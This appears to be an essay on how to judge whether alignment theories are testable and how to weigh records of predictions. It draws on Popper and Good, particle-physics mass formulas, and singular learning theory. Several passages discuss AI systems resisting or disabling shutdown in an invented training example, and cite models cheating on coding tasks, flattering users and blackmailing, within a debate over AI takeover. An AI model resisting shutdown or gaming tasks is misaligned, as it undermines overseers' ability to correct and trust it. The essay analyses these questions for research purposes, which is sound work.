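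Popper wanted people to agree on what would count as a refutation before they made the observations. But he did not consider untestable theories worthless. An untestable theory may contain something true and become testable later. Newton's account of how the Moon's gravity causes tides developed from the astrological belief that heavenly bodies influence events on Earth, and Popper thought Galileo had rejected the Moon's role in the tides because of that association. Until a theory becomes testable, nobody can claim that observations support it.

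### Support as well as refutation

People influenced by Popper sometimes say that evidence can refute a theory but never support it. Good disagreed, and pointed out that if one outcome of an experiment could undermine a hypothesis, another outcome must be able to support it. The reason is a basic rule of probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Here P(H) is the probability you give the hypothesis before the experiment, and P(H | E) is the probability you will give it if you observe result E. Your present estimate is therefore a weighted average of the two estimates you might have afterwards. Suppose you give the hypothesis a 50% chance and think the experiment's two possible results are equally likely. If one result would lower your estimate to 20%, the other must raise it to 80%.

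If an author insists that no experiment on today's AI models could count against a theory, then no such experiment can count in its favour either, and the author should not cite any as support.

Good added the condition that people must be able to observe every outcome. His exception was the hypothesis that there is life after death, because the dead could discover that it is true but not that it is false. The prediction that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone has the opposite problem. Nobody would be left to confirm it, although people could still look for earlier signs.

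### Three ways to be wrong

In an invented example, a research group wants AI systems to accept being switched off. The group calls a system indifferent if it values being switched off exactly as much as continuing to run, and proves that an indifferent system will never give up anything to prevent a shutdown. The group then trains language models to be indifferent and forecasts that they will disable a scheduled shutdown in at most 2% of test runs, even when doing so would help them finish a task.

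A counterexample would refute the theorem. For example, the definition might require the two values to be equal only on average. A system could then prefer to keep running in some situations and to be switched off in others, and it would make sacrifices to prevent shutdown in the former. The group could repair the theorem by requiring equal values in every situation, but training would then have to produce indifference everywhere, which makes the bridging assumption harder to satisfy. If Lean has accepted the proof, a counterexample of this kind shows that the formal statement differs from the group's description of it.

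The bridging assumption that the training produces indifferent models could be false even if the theorem is correct. Researchers could test it by giving a trained model choices between a better score and a longer run. If the model regularly accepts a worse score to keep running, it isn't indifferent and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The forecast is wrong if the models disable the shutdown in, say, 12% of runs, but that number alone doesn't show why. The training may have failed, or the models may have deleted the shutdown script while tidying up files, without understanding what it did. A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. For example, a model that never notices the script won't disable it, whatever its values.

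None of this would make the group's proof invalid, and critics who treat a missed forecast that way may throw out some useful mathematics.

### Four questions for the author

A reader who can contact the author, or who is reviewing the proposal for a journal or a funder, can ask:

1. What result could someone obtain within a year, using AI models that already exist, that would count against the theory?
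2. How large an effect does the theory predict?
3. What result do supporters of rival explanations expect?
4. What will you give up if the result goes against you?

The limit of one year is arbitrary, but it rules out answers about systems that nobody has built.

A prediction is easier to refute if it specifies the size of an effect and not just its direction. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl observed that physicists usually predict a number, so more precise measurements make their theories harder to confirm. Psychologists usually predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ at least slightly, so with enough data even a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of a statistically significant success. "Larger models will resist shutdown more often than smaller ones" is a weak prediction of this kind,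 while "The rate will triple each time the model becomes ten times larger" is much easier to refute.

Rival explanations matter because a result that looks bad for a theory may be even worse for the alternatives. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of an urn with 100 balls, each either black or white. Suppose someone draws a ball 90,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets a black one 45,300 times. If half the balls are black, we would expect 45,000, so the result is two standard errors too high, and many researchers would reject the hypothesis. But the result strongly supports it, because with 51 black balls we would expect 45,900, which makes the result about 400 times less probable than with 50, and any other number of black balls makes it less probable still.

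In one exchange about predictions of AI catastrophe, a participant argued that falsifiability is always relative. If two people expect the same events right up to the end, no earlier observation can show which of them is right, and it is unfair to call only one of their theories unfalsifiable. A critic replied that some theories are empty regardless of what they are compared with. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" could each turn out to be false, but "the sky may or may not be green" could not. Both were right, because a theory has to exclude something, and a test can distinguish two theories only if they predict different results.

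Asking what the author will give up if the forecast fails prevents the author from later defending the theorem instead. In the invented example, a bad result should lead the group to give up its claim about training, but not its proof.

Tests on language models are further complicated because the models' training text can include theories about how AI systems behave. A model that resists shutdown might be imitating those texts. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", and suspected that psychoanalysts' expectations affected what their patients told them. A prediction about behaviour that nobody has described in public would be a better test.

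### A bad answer and a good answer

Both of the following answers are invented. Suppose a reviewer asks the group what result in the next year would count against its claim that the training makes models indifferent to shutdown. A bad answer would be:

> Our theorem establishes that an indifferent system never resists shutdown. If a model does resist, it was not truly indifferent. We expect more capable models to come closer to the ideal, and future experiments will clarify how this happens.

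No result could conflict with this. If a model accepts shutdown, the group can count it as a success, and if it resists, the group can say that the model wasn't indifferent. The answer contains no number, and the only prediction in it has no date. A good answer would be:

> We will describe the shutdown in words we never used in training and run each model 1,000 times on a variety of tasks. We expect our models to disable the shutdown in at most 2% of runs. Some researchers think we have only taught the models to react to certain phrases, and they expect about 15%, the same as for models without our training. We will include only models that can explain, in a separate test, what the shutdown script does. If the rate is above 8%, we will withdraw the claim that our training produces indifference. We will keep the theorem but stop presenting it as a reason to trust our models. If the rate is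 between 2% and 8%, our forecast will have failed, but we will consider the broader claim undecided.

The group chose a test where its critics expect a different result, and it excluded models that might pass because they don't understand the script. If the true rate were 2% and the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, so bad luck could not explain a rate of 8%. One weakness is that the group doesn't explain why it chose 8%, and a sceptic might reasonably ask for 5%.

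### Whether alignment theory can meet this standard

Many alignment researchers would object that these questions suit proposals about today's models, but not theories about systems that don't exist yet.

Critics regard this as an excuse. One person with a background in AI research read some of the alignment work on LessWrong and compared it to inventing a fictional world. The reader said the writers often left basic terms undefined and combined vague mathematics with loose reasoning to reach the conclusions they preferred, and called this "mathiness".

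*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current training methods give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that sufficiently powerful systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues, who have a stake in the matter as founders of the AI company Mechanize, say it would be unreasonable to demand an experiment on a superintelligent system. They want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes none.

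Yudkowsky and Soares cite the behaviour of existing models as evidence of "alien drives". Their list includes cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, antisemitic outbursts and blackmail. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. Both sides can explain the same behaviour after the fact, as in Popper's story of the two men. To settle the dispute, they would have to agree beforehand on a behaviour that would be alien but not human.

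Yudkowsky and Soares have a better candidate in the strange ways models respond to inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues answer that superintelligent systems might not face such inputs. This may be true, but it is a bridging assumption of their own.

Barnett and colleagues also observe that millions of people use AI models every day and rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the time before AI systems could succeed in killing us and the time after, and people can test their ideas only in the first period. On this view, weaker systems might behave well whether or not more powerful ones would try to kill us.

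Eliezer Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* uses a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, to illustrate the danger of relying on past success. The scheme's spokesperson tells people to ignore abstract theories because everyone who has invested so far got back 144% of their money two years later. That record may be accurate, but the scheme will still collapse when new money runs out.

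The parable is a good argument against trusting a record without asking what produced it. But a theory that today's good behaviour will end should, where possible, have consequences that people can check early. Someone who suspects a Ponzi scheme, for example, can predict what an auditor will find in its accounts long before it collapses.

Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between before and after. They expect a long intermediate stage in which AI systems, like a company such as Microsoft, can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage. This is plausible, but nobody can yet test whether the fixes will keep working on systems far more capable than people. The four questions apply to Barnett and colleagues as much as to the people they criticise.

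### Mathematics before experiments

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents (systems that pursue goals) are. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science and finds it hard to see how experiments would help at present. Physicists observe a phenomenon and look for the underlying laws, but according to Altair, AI researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and must work out what follows from them. Altair also believes that powerful agents do not exist yet and that building them for an experiment would be far too dangerous.

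This has precedents. Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot compute before anyone had built a modern one, and theorists learned a lot about quantum computers before the first one ran. Altair also mentions cosmologists, who cannot experiment on the origin of the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions mostly right.

The precedents from physics are less helpful than those from computing. Cosmologists can measure radiation left over from the early universe, and these measurements have refuted some of their theories. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had already measured how neutrons behaved in a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a chain reaction. Critics of agent foundations are asking for tests on existing models that would play a similar role.

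An anonymous commenter made this criticism at length in a reply to Altair. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones don't, and researchers can only tell them apart by observation. Theorists can already study humans and today's AI models, both of which behave like agents in some ways but not in others. The commenter asked why a theory of agents that explains nothing about either should apply to the first powerful AI systems, which may be just as messy.

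The commenter also warned against the story in which Einstein is asked what he would have done if the eclipse measurements had contradicted his theory. In it, he replies that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. People repeat the story because Einstein was right, but Eddington was wrong when he dismissed unwelcome data with similar confidence.

Another commenter, aysja, replied that many fundamental ideas came from thinking rather than experiments, including Turing machines and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure that does not simply repeat. Most such ideas fail, as do most experiments. The critic answered that the successful ideas became reliable only after scientists had tested and corrected them. Schrödinger's prediction supports both sides, since he reached it by reasoning and biologists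 could later compare it with the structure of DNA.

In the same discussion, Altair clarified that the field is supposed to engage with reality eventually. Altair worries constantly about whether assumptions are realistic. He hopes for a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but did not yet have one after more than three years of work. So part of the disagreement is about when to expect such predictions. It seems reasonable to let theorists work for years without an experiment, as long as they don't present unfinished theories as established facts about AI.

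Other defenders think that some conceptual work needs a different standard. One compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, and suggests borrowing methods from theoretical computer science. Computer scientists have not settled whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, but they have proved that certain techniques cannot settle it on their own, which lets them dismiss many attempted proofs quickly.

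The defender thinks the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal can be useful in the same way. Anyone who argues that AI systems will automatically share our values has to explain what besides intelligence would make them do so. A few exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple system, would not change this. Critics can attack the claim without an experiment by finding a sound argument that intelligence alone leads to shared values. The comparison is imperfect because the computer scientists proved their results, while the claim about goals rests on an informal argument.

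Defenders also point out that experiments on today's models have their own untested assumption that the findings will apply to much more capable systems. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks experimental work is automatically relevant. But experimenters can at least check whether a finding from one generation of models holds in the next, and theorists could make predictions about the same comparison.

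### What an untestable proposal can claim

Not having a test limits how confident a theory's author should be and what the author can ask other people to rely on, though it does not make the theory false.

An untestable proposal can clarify a concept. In the invented example, the group's definition of indifference distinguishes a system that doesn't care about being switched off from one that would like to keep running but has learned not to resist. Experimenters might not have thought to look for that difference. An untestable proposal can also prove conditional results, such as "if a system is indifferent in every situation, it will give up nothing to prevent a shutdown", which may help engineers decide what to aim for. A proof that no method can work for every possible system can save people from looking for one.

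A proposal should not claim numerical precision about real systems if nobody can measure its quantities in them. Suppose a theorist derives that AI systems become dangerous when their "autonomy" exceeds 0.83. The figure may follow from the equations, but if nobody can measure autonomy in a real system, nobody can tell whether the right figure is 0.83 or 0.4. The theorist could honestly claim that the model contains a threshold and explain which assumptions produce it.

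An untestable proposal cannot provide a safety guarantee for a deployed system. The system already exists, so people can test at least some of the assumptions that connect it to the mathematics. If the author says that the theory makes no predictions about existing systems, the proposal cannot be a reason to believe that one of them is safe.

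## Weighing a record of predictions

Once an author has named results that would count against a proposal, readers can track how its predictions turn out. The fifth check is to weigh that record, which consists of every prediction made before anyone knew the answer, including those that failed.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if other people did not expect it to succeed. Suppose a result has a 90% chance of happening if the theory is true. If everyone else gives it a 30% chance and it happens, the odds on the theory triple, because 90 is three times 30. The odds don't change if everyone else also gave it 90%. Particle physics is a good field in which to practise weighing predictions, because its predictions have dates and its results have standard errors.

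### Koide's formula and the mass of the tau

The muon and the tau are short-lived particles that behave like heavier versions of the electron. At the end of 1981 the physicist Yoshio Koide was working on models in which such particles consist of smaller ones, and came across a simple relation between the three masses:

(m_e + m_μ + m_τ) / (√m_e + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3

*New sum rules of the Koide type* (2026) notes that this ratio always lies between 1/3 and 1. Three equal masses give 1/3, and the ratio approaches 1 if one mass is far larger than the others, so 2/3 is exactly halfway.

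The formula has no adjustable numbers, so two of the masses determine the third. The Particle Data Group's *Leptons* (2024), a summary by the international collaboration that averages such measurements, gives 0.510999 MeV for the electron and 105.6584 MeV for the muon. (An MeV is a thousandth of a GeV.) The two masses add up to 106.1694 and their square roots to 10.99387. Writing x for the square root of the tau's mass, the formula becomes

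3 × (106.1694 + x²) = 2 × (10.99387 + x)²

or x² − 43.9755x + 76.778 = 0. The solutions are x = 42.1541 and x = 1.8214, and squaring them gives a tau mass of 1776.97 MeV or 3.3 MeV. Physicists already knew that the tau was far heavier than 3.3 MeV, so only 1776.97 was a serious candidate.

The measured tau mass in 1982 was 1784.2 MeV, with a standard error of 3.2, according to Koide (2018) in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?*. The prediction from Koide's formula was 2.3 standard errors too low, a gap that large arising by chance about one time in 40. Rivero and Gsponer (2008), in *The strange formula of Dr. Koide*, report that Koide had added a correction term by January 1983 to make the formula fit. This post hoc adjustment made an accurate formula worse.

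In 1992 the BES experiment in Beijing measured the tau's mass again, using collisions with just enough energy to produce a pair of taus. It had only 14 usable events but reduced the uncertainty from 3 or 4 MeV to about half an MeV (Zhang, 2026, *Overview of tau lepton physics at super tau-charm factory*). The new value was more than 7 MeV below the old one, and Koide's correction term was no longer necessary. The last row below comes from the Particle Data Group's *τ MASS*.

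| Measurement | Tau mass (MeV) | Distance from 1776.97, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted value in 1982 | 1784.2 ± 3.2 | 2.3 |
| BES, 1992 | 1776.9 ± 0.5 | 0.1 |
| BES III, 2014 | 1776.91 ± 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Belle II, 2023 | 1777.09 ± 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Current average | 1776.93 ± 0.09 | 0.4 |

The Belle II experiment in Japan produced what was then the most precise single measurement of the tau lepton's mass. Adachi, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measurement of the τ-lepton mass with the Belle II experiment* that they tested their method and estimated its uncertainties before looking at the central value, so they could not have steered it towards Koide's number.

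If the formula is exact, today's average had about a 73% chance of falling within 0.1 MeV of 1776.97. Someone who relied only on the 1982 measurement would have put the chance at about 0.2%. The success therefore raises the odds that the formula is exact by a factor of nearly 400.

A competing formula shows why a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a fit to a known value. In 1979 Asim Barut published a formula that uses the electron's mass and the fine-structure constant, α, to calculate a tau mass of 1786.2 MeV. In 1982 this was 0.6 standard errors from the measured value, so anyone choosing by fit alone would have preferred Barut's formula to Koide's. Barut's result is now about 100 standard errors from the measured value.

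Koide's formula deserves credit only for predicting the change in the tau's measured mass from 1784 to 1777 MeV, not for all its correct digits. With the 1982 value of the mass, the ratio that the formula sets at 2/3 was already 0.6671, close enough to notice.

### Why nobody can explain it

The formula has elegant restatements. Under the formula, an arrow whose coordinates are the three square roots makes an angle of exactly 45° with the direction in which all three coordinates are equal. *The Koide Lepton Mass Formula and Geometry of Circles* (Kocik, 2012) relates the formula to a theorem by Descartes about touching circles, although its circles cross at about 48°. Neither restatement explains why particles should obey the formula.

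Koide published a possible reason in 1990. In his model, a new field settles into the state of lowest energy, and the three masses depend on the squares of its values there. The ratio is 2/3 for any values of two of the model's parameters. But this result depends on which terms Koide included in the expression for the energy, and adding another simple term would change it. Wyler's derivation contains the same kind of hidden choice.

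Koide's more serious objection is that the formula works for the wrong kind of mass. Experimenters measure the pole mass, the mass of a particle travelling freely. The masses in a theory's equations are running masses, which change with energy as α does. A model like Koide's predicts a relation between running masses, so he says the measured masses should never satisfy it.

Physicists convert a measured mass into a running mass with a correction that depends on the mass itself. It lowers the muon's mass by about 1% relative to the tau's, and the electron's by about 3%. With running masses at the energy of the Z boson, the ratio is 0.6679 instead of 0.6667. That is only 0.2% too high, but it is more than 90 standard errors. Choosing a different energy would not change the ratio much. *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio and its Standard Model calibration* (2026) shows that, to a first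 approximation, all three running masses change with energy by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio.

In 2009 Yukinari Sumino proposed that a family of undiscovered particles might cancel the troublesome part of the correction. Koide found this attractive but listed serious defects, including unwanted particle decays, and helped develop a modified version. The problem is still open. *Effective flavor interaction for the charged-lepton mass hierarchy and the Koide relation* (2026) and *Charged-Lepton Koide Geometry from a Green-Dressed Compact Family Cycle* (2026) both offer new derivations but acknowledge that they lack a mechanism to make the relation hold for measured masses.

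A reader has to weigh a factor of nearly 400 against the absence of any accepted mechanism. Someone who started with odds of 10,000 to 1 against such a mechanism could still reasonably call the formula a coincidence, but someone who started at 50 to 1 should now think it probably means something. Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's light also went unexplained for decades.

More successes of the same kind would help, but attempts to extend the formula to quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, are unconvincing. Rivero and Gsponer found that it fits all six quarks to about 5%. As a warning about how easily one can match a beautiful number, they also reported a colleague's observation that their sum, 1.572, was almost exactly π/2. Kocik reports a fit to 0.1% for the three heaviest quarks, and *New sum rules of the Koide type* uses a different set of three and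 replaces each mass with its inverse. There are 20 ways to choose three quarks out of six, or 40 if inverses are allowed. If the ratios were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there would be roughly an 8% chance that at least one of the 40 fell within 0.1% of the formula's value, 2/3, and a better than even chance that one fell within 1%.

It would also help to know how many other people had predicted the tau's mass before 1992, since one formula among hundreds could have been right by luck. Nobody seems to have counted those predictions, but someone did count the ones for the Higgs boson.

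### Ninety-six predictions of the Higgs mass

Schücker began collecting published predictions of the Higgs boson's mass in *Higgs-mass predictions* (2007), five years before the particle was discovered. The seventh version of the list has 96 entries, from 109 GeV to a billion billion GeV, as well as 37 upper and two lower limits. The theories behind them include supersymmetry (the idea that every known particle has an undiscovered partner), extra dimensions of space, and Higgs bosons made of other particles. The list includes Chamseddine and Connes's prediction of 170 ± 10 GeV.

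The measured mass of the Higgs boson is 125.13 GeV, with a standard error of 0.11 GeV, according to the Particle Data Group's *Gauge and Higgs Bosons* (2026). Of the 96 predictions, 83 include an interval, and 27 of those intervals contain the measured mass.

| Stated uncertainty | Predictions | Intervals containing 125.13 GeV |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 GeV or less | 22 | 3 |
| More than ±5 but less than ±20 GeV | 34 | 14 |
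| ±20 GeV or more | 27 | 10 |
| None given | 13 | – |

About a third of the intervals were right, but many were so wide that they were almost certain to be. One ran from 72 to 322 GeV. It is more useful to compare the predictions with what physicists could already infer from existing measurements and the Standard Model alone. A working group at CERN used these to estimate 150 ± 36 GeV, or 114 to 186 GeV, so a theory that predicted the same range would have told physicists nothing new.

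A successful prediction is stronger evidence when its interval is narrower, because it was more likely to fail. Suppose all masses between 114 and 186 GeV seemed equally likely beforehand. An interval of ±2.2 GeV covers 4.4 of those 72 GeV, so its chance of succeeding by luck is about one in 16, and a success multiplies the odds on the theory by about 16. A successful interval of ±5 GeV multiplies them by about seven. The interval from 72 to 322 GeV contains the whole range, so it was certain to succeed and its success doesn't change the odds.

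A factor of 16 would be useful evidence for a single theory, but there were dozens. Of the 22 narrowest intervals, 18 were centred between 114 and 186 GeV. Placing those 18 at random over that range would give about a 74% chance that at least one contained the true mass, and about a one in eight chance that three or more did. So three successes are slightly more than random guessing would usually produce, but too few to show that any of the theories is right.

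Suppose a physicist in 2011 thought there was a 10% chance that one of the 96 theories was correct, without favouring any of them. Each theory then had a probability of about 0.1%, and a success worth a factor of 16 would raise that to only about 1.7%.

The catalogue also makes the field look better than it was. Schücker left out older predictions of a Higgs boson mass below 114 GeV, which experiments had already ruled out. The entries are not independent either, since one physicist co-wrote 12 of them. Another group predicted 275 ± 25 GeV in the first version of a paper and 124 ± 10 GeV in the sixth, so a reader who saw only the sixth would count it as a success without knowing about the earlier failed prediction.

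Stating a prediction to many digits doesn't make up for the lack of a good reason behind it. The most precise prediction in the catalogue is 161.8033989 GeV, which is 100 times the golden ratio. Schücker listed only a question mark for the technique used to derive it, and the prediction is wrong by more than 36 GeV.

Perhaps the best record belongs to a 1993 paper by D. E. and S. H. Kahana, which treats the Higgs boson as two top quarks bound together. It predicted masses of 125 ± 5 GeV for the Higgs boson and 175 ± 5 GeV for the top quark, two years before physicists discovered the top quark with a mass in that range. Two successful predictions with such narrow ranges are much more impressive than one when they come from the same model. But the Particle Data Group's summary shows that the Higgs boson is produced and decays at about the rates the Standard Model predicts, so the measurements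 do not require a composite particle.

### One theory at both 126 and 150 GeV

The remaining narrow successes came from papers that each gave two different masses. Gogoladze, Okada and Shafi obtained 117 ± 4 and 125 ± 4 GeV in 2007 by assuming different energies at which an extra dimension becomes important. The catalogue lists both 126.3 ± 2.2 GeV and 150 ± 24 GeV from a single 2009 paper by Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich.

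Shaposhnikov and Wetterich assumed that gravity is "asymptotically safe", meaning its strength levels off at extremely high energies instead of growing without limit. They also assumed that no new particles matter below the energies where gravity becomes strong. These assumptions leave open whether gravity pushes the Higgs field's self-interaction towards zero or away from it. If it pushes towards zero, the Higgs boson's mass must be close to 126 GeV. If it pushes away, any mass between about 126 and 174 GeV is possible, a range the catalogue records as 150 ± 24 GeV.

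The paper states the condition for each answer and favours the condition that leads to 126 GeV, so it would be unfair to call this hedging. But the successful prediction depended on the whole set of assumptions, including the one about the direction of the push. A Higgs boson of 160 GeV would have ruled out that set but not asymptotic safety itself. The measurement therefore supports asymptotic safety less strongly than the narrow interval suggests.

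Suppose a reader in 2009 gave the two directions equal chances. Half of the theory's probability then falls on an interval 4.4 GeV wide, and the rest is spread over 48 GeV, so the success supports the theory by a factor of about eight instead of 16. The paper's preference for 126 GeV would justify a factor between the two.

### Good's scoring rule

Multiplying factors soon becomes awkward, so statisticians often add their logarithms instead. The logarithm of the factor by which a result changes the odds is called the weight of evidence. Good measures it in bans, a unit named by Alan Turing. One ban multiplies the odds by ten, two bans by a hundred, and minus one ban divides them by ten. For a formula that gives a single number, he offers a rule of thumb:

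evidence in bans = n − 0.217 × (s² − 1)

Here n is the number of correct digits and s is the gap between the formula and the measurement, in standard errors. Good allows n to be a fraction and includes the measurement's uncertainty when calculating it, so n does not count unmeasured digits. If the formula and the measurement agree to within one part in 10,000, including the uncertainty, n is 4.

The other term penalizes misses. The penalty is zero for a gap of one standard error, 1.7 bans for three, 5.2 for five and about 21 for ten. Because the gap is squared, a large enough miss cancels any number of correct digits.

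For Koide's formula, the rule gives 1.3 bans with the 1982 measurement and 4.3 with today's average. By this estimate, the evidence for the formula has grown by three bans, a factor of about 1,000, since publication. The direct calculation gave a factor of nearly 400, so the estimate is reasonably close for a rule of thumb.

One then adds the evidence to the logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds one would have given the formula before seeing how well it fits. Good calls estimating the prior odds the most difficult and controversial part. For simple formulas, he ranked numbers and operations by how naturally they occur in physics, using a count from two articles and his own judgement. The number 2 came first, 6 came sixth, π ninth and 5 thirteenth. He gave the item with rank r a probability of 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)).

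Lenz's formula for the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, 6π⁵, contains 6, π, 5 and exponentiation, which ranks seventh. Multiplying their probabilities gives about one in 5.8 million. This rises to about one in 6,300, or 3.8 digits of complexity, after adjustments for the order of the factors, the option of dividing instead of multiplying, and the fact that nobody would consider a formula whose value was completely the wrong size. The formula has 4.7 correct digits, so it scores 4.7 − 3.8 = 0.9 before any penalty for missing.

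Good scored seven formulas for this ratio, and only Lenz's got a positive score. Eddington's scored −3.5, and one of Good's own, published in 1960, scored −4.4. But better measurements have ruled out all seven as exact formulas.

### Good's bet on the neutron and the proton

Good also tried this approach on a newer formula of his own. A neutron is about 0.14% heavier than a proton, and he proposed that the exact proportion was

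(m_n − m_p) / m_p = (136/720) × α′

The 136 came from Eddington, and 720 is 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The symbol α′ is a modified fine-structure constant, about 18 parts in a million larger than α. Good justified the change with an argument from relativity. He replaced the electron speed that α originally stood for with the corresponding rapidity, a measure of speed that is easier to add.

This modification brought the formula much closer to the measured value. The best measurement in 1989 was 0.001378416, with a standard error of 0.000000006. With ordinary α the formula gives 0.001378389, about 4.5 standard errors too low. With α′ it gives 0.001378413, 0.4 standard errors away.

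The rule of thumb gives the α′ version 5.4 bans. Good made a more careful calculation and obtained a factor of 83,000, or 4.9 bans. He then built up the prior probability from separate judgements:

- Other masses would have been about as natural to divide by as the proton's, so he divided by 3.
- He gave 136 between a one in ten and a one in four chance of being a fundamental number.
- He gave the number under 136 between a one in 20 and a one in ten chance of being a whole number for some physical reason.
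- If it was a whole number, he gave 720 between a one in 20 and a one in five chance of being the right one.

Together these gave a probability between 1/12,000 and 1/600. Good divided by 3 again for using α′, which gave 1/36,000 to 1/1,800. He then multiplied by 83,000 to get odds between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in favour of the formula.

Physicists have since measured the masses much more precisely. The 2022 values from CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, put the ratio of the neutron's mass to the proton's at 1.00137841946, with a standard error of 0.00000000040. With today's α, Good's formula gives 1.00137841328. The gap is 15.4 standard errors, and the rule of thumb now gives

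5.3 − 0.217 × (15.4² − 1) ≈ −46 bans

This would divide the odds by 10^46 if the standard error were exactly right, but Good himself warned that physicists have tended to underestimate their errors. If the true standard error were three times as large, the gap would be about five standard errors and the evidence would be close to zero bans, leaving the odds near Good's prior of at least 1,800 to 1 against. The formula is almost certainly not exact, but it is correct to about one part in 220,000, and some unknown theory might explain why it comes so close.

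A formula with odds of 10 to 1 in its favour should fail about one time in 11, so one failure doesn't prove that the odds were wrong. However, Good seems to have been too generous to 136, Eddington's number. He gave it up to a one in four chance of being fundamental, even though he acknowledged that experiments had refuted Eddington's testable predictions. With a chance of one in 1,000, the same calculation gives odds of between 5 and 43 to 1 against the formula. Good did publish every judgement, so anyone can replace the ones they reject and redo the calculation.

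Good also hoped the formula was part of a larger pattern. For several other pairs of particles, the proportional difference in mass was close to a whole number, such as 48, 2, 3 or 6, times the same quantity. A pair containing the heavy bottom quark gave 0.26 ± 0.15, which did not fit, and he restricted the pattern to lighter quarks. He thought the odds that the remaining pattern meant something were between 100 to 1 and 2,000 to 1 in favour. The pattern includes the formula for the neutron and the proton, so it cannot be exact either.

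### A scoring sheet

A reader can record any prediction under five headings. The examples are Koide's and Good's.

| Heading | What to write down | Koide's tau mass | Good's mass difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date stated | When the author published this version, and what people knew by then | 1982, ten years before the decisive measurement | About 1989, when the formula already fitted |
| Precision | The value or range, and any conditions | 1776.97 MeV, with no free parameters | One exact value, using α′ instead of α |
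| Rivals' forecasts | What others expected, with their uncertainty | 1784.2 ± 3.2 MeV from measurement, 1786.2 MeV from Barut | No theory gave another exact value |
| Outcome | The result, and the gap in standard errors | 1776.93 ± 0.09 MeV, a gap of 0.4 | A gap of about 15 |
| Misses | Failed predictions, dropped versions and excluded cases | A correction added in 1983 and later dropped; uneven results for quarks | The version with ordinary α; the particles with bottom quarks |

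Each revision of a prediction should have its own row in the record. If the author gave two answers under different conditions, the record should include both, with the probability the author gave to each condition. If no one recorded what rivals expected, leaving that entry blank is better than guessing it after seeing the result.

Alignment theories rarely predict a number to several digits, so Good's rule seldom applies to them. Comparing probabilities works for any prediction, such as whether a model will resist being switched off. Suppose a theorist gives each of five predictions a 90% chance, and others give each a 30% chance. Each success triples the odds on the theory, and each failure divides them by seven, because the theorist gave failure a 10% chance and the others gave it 70%.

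If three of the five predictions succeed, the theorist can truthfully report three surprising successes, which together multiply the odds on the theory by 27. But the two failures divide those odds by 49, so the full record lowers them.

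## What formal alignment theories have predicted so far

Few alignment theories have made more than one or two predictions. Three of the research programmes below have led to experiments that could have contradicted them: singular learning theory, a programme for explaining neural networks without sampling, and a proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down. A fourth, on natural latents, has produced theorems and an informal prediction. In each case, the tested claim is much narrower than a claim about the safety of advanced AI.

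### Singular learning theory

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes them to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the weights is best and that the loss rises in every direction around it. This assumption fails for neural networks because many settings can work equally well. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models.

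The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can change without making the loss much worse. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a model with a single weight w and loss w², the loss stays below 0.0001 while w is between −0.01 and 0.01. This range shrinks as the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is ten times wider and shrinks as the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. An ordinary quadratic minimum in d weights has a λ of d/2, and a more degenerate solution with the same number of weights has a lower one.

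The coefficient matters because it affects what a network learns. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data, approximately prefers the solution with the smallest value of

nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The learner prefers the first, simpler solution until it has seen about 31,000 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in stages, with fairly sudden changes between them.

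To test any of this, researchers need to measure λ, which they usually estimate by taking many small random steps around a solution and recording how much the loss rises. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) compared such estimates with exact values for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. A single matrix could replace the whole network, but the weights are still degenerate. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves the output unchanged. The estimates agreed well with the exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters, even when the researchers first had to find the solution by ordinary training.

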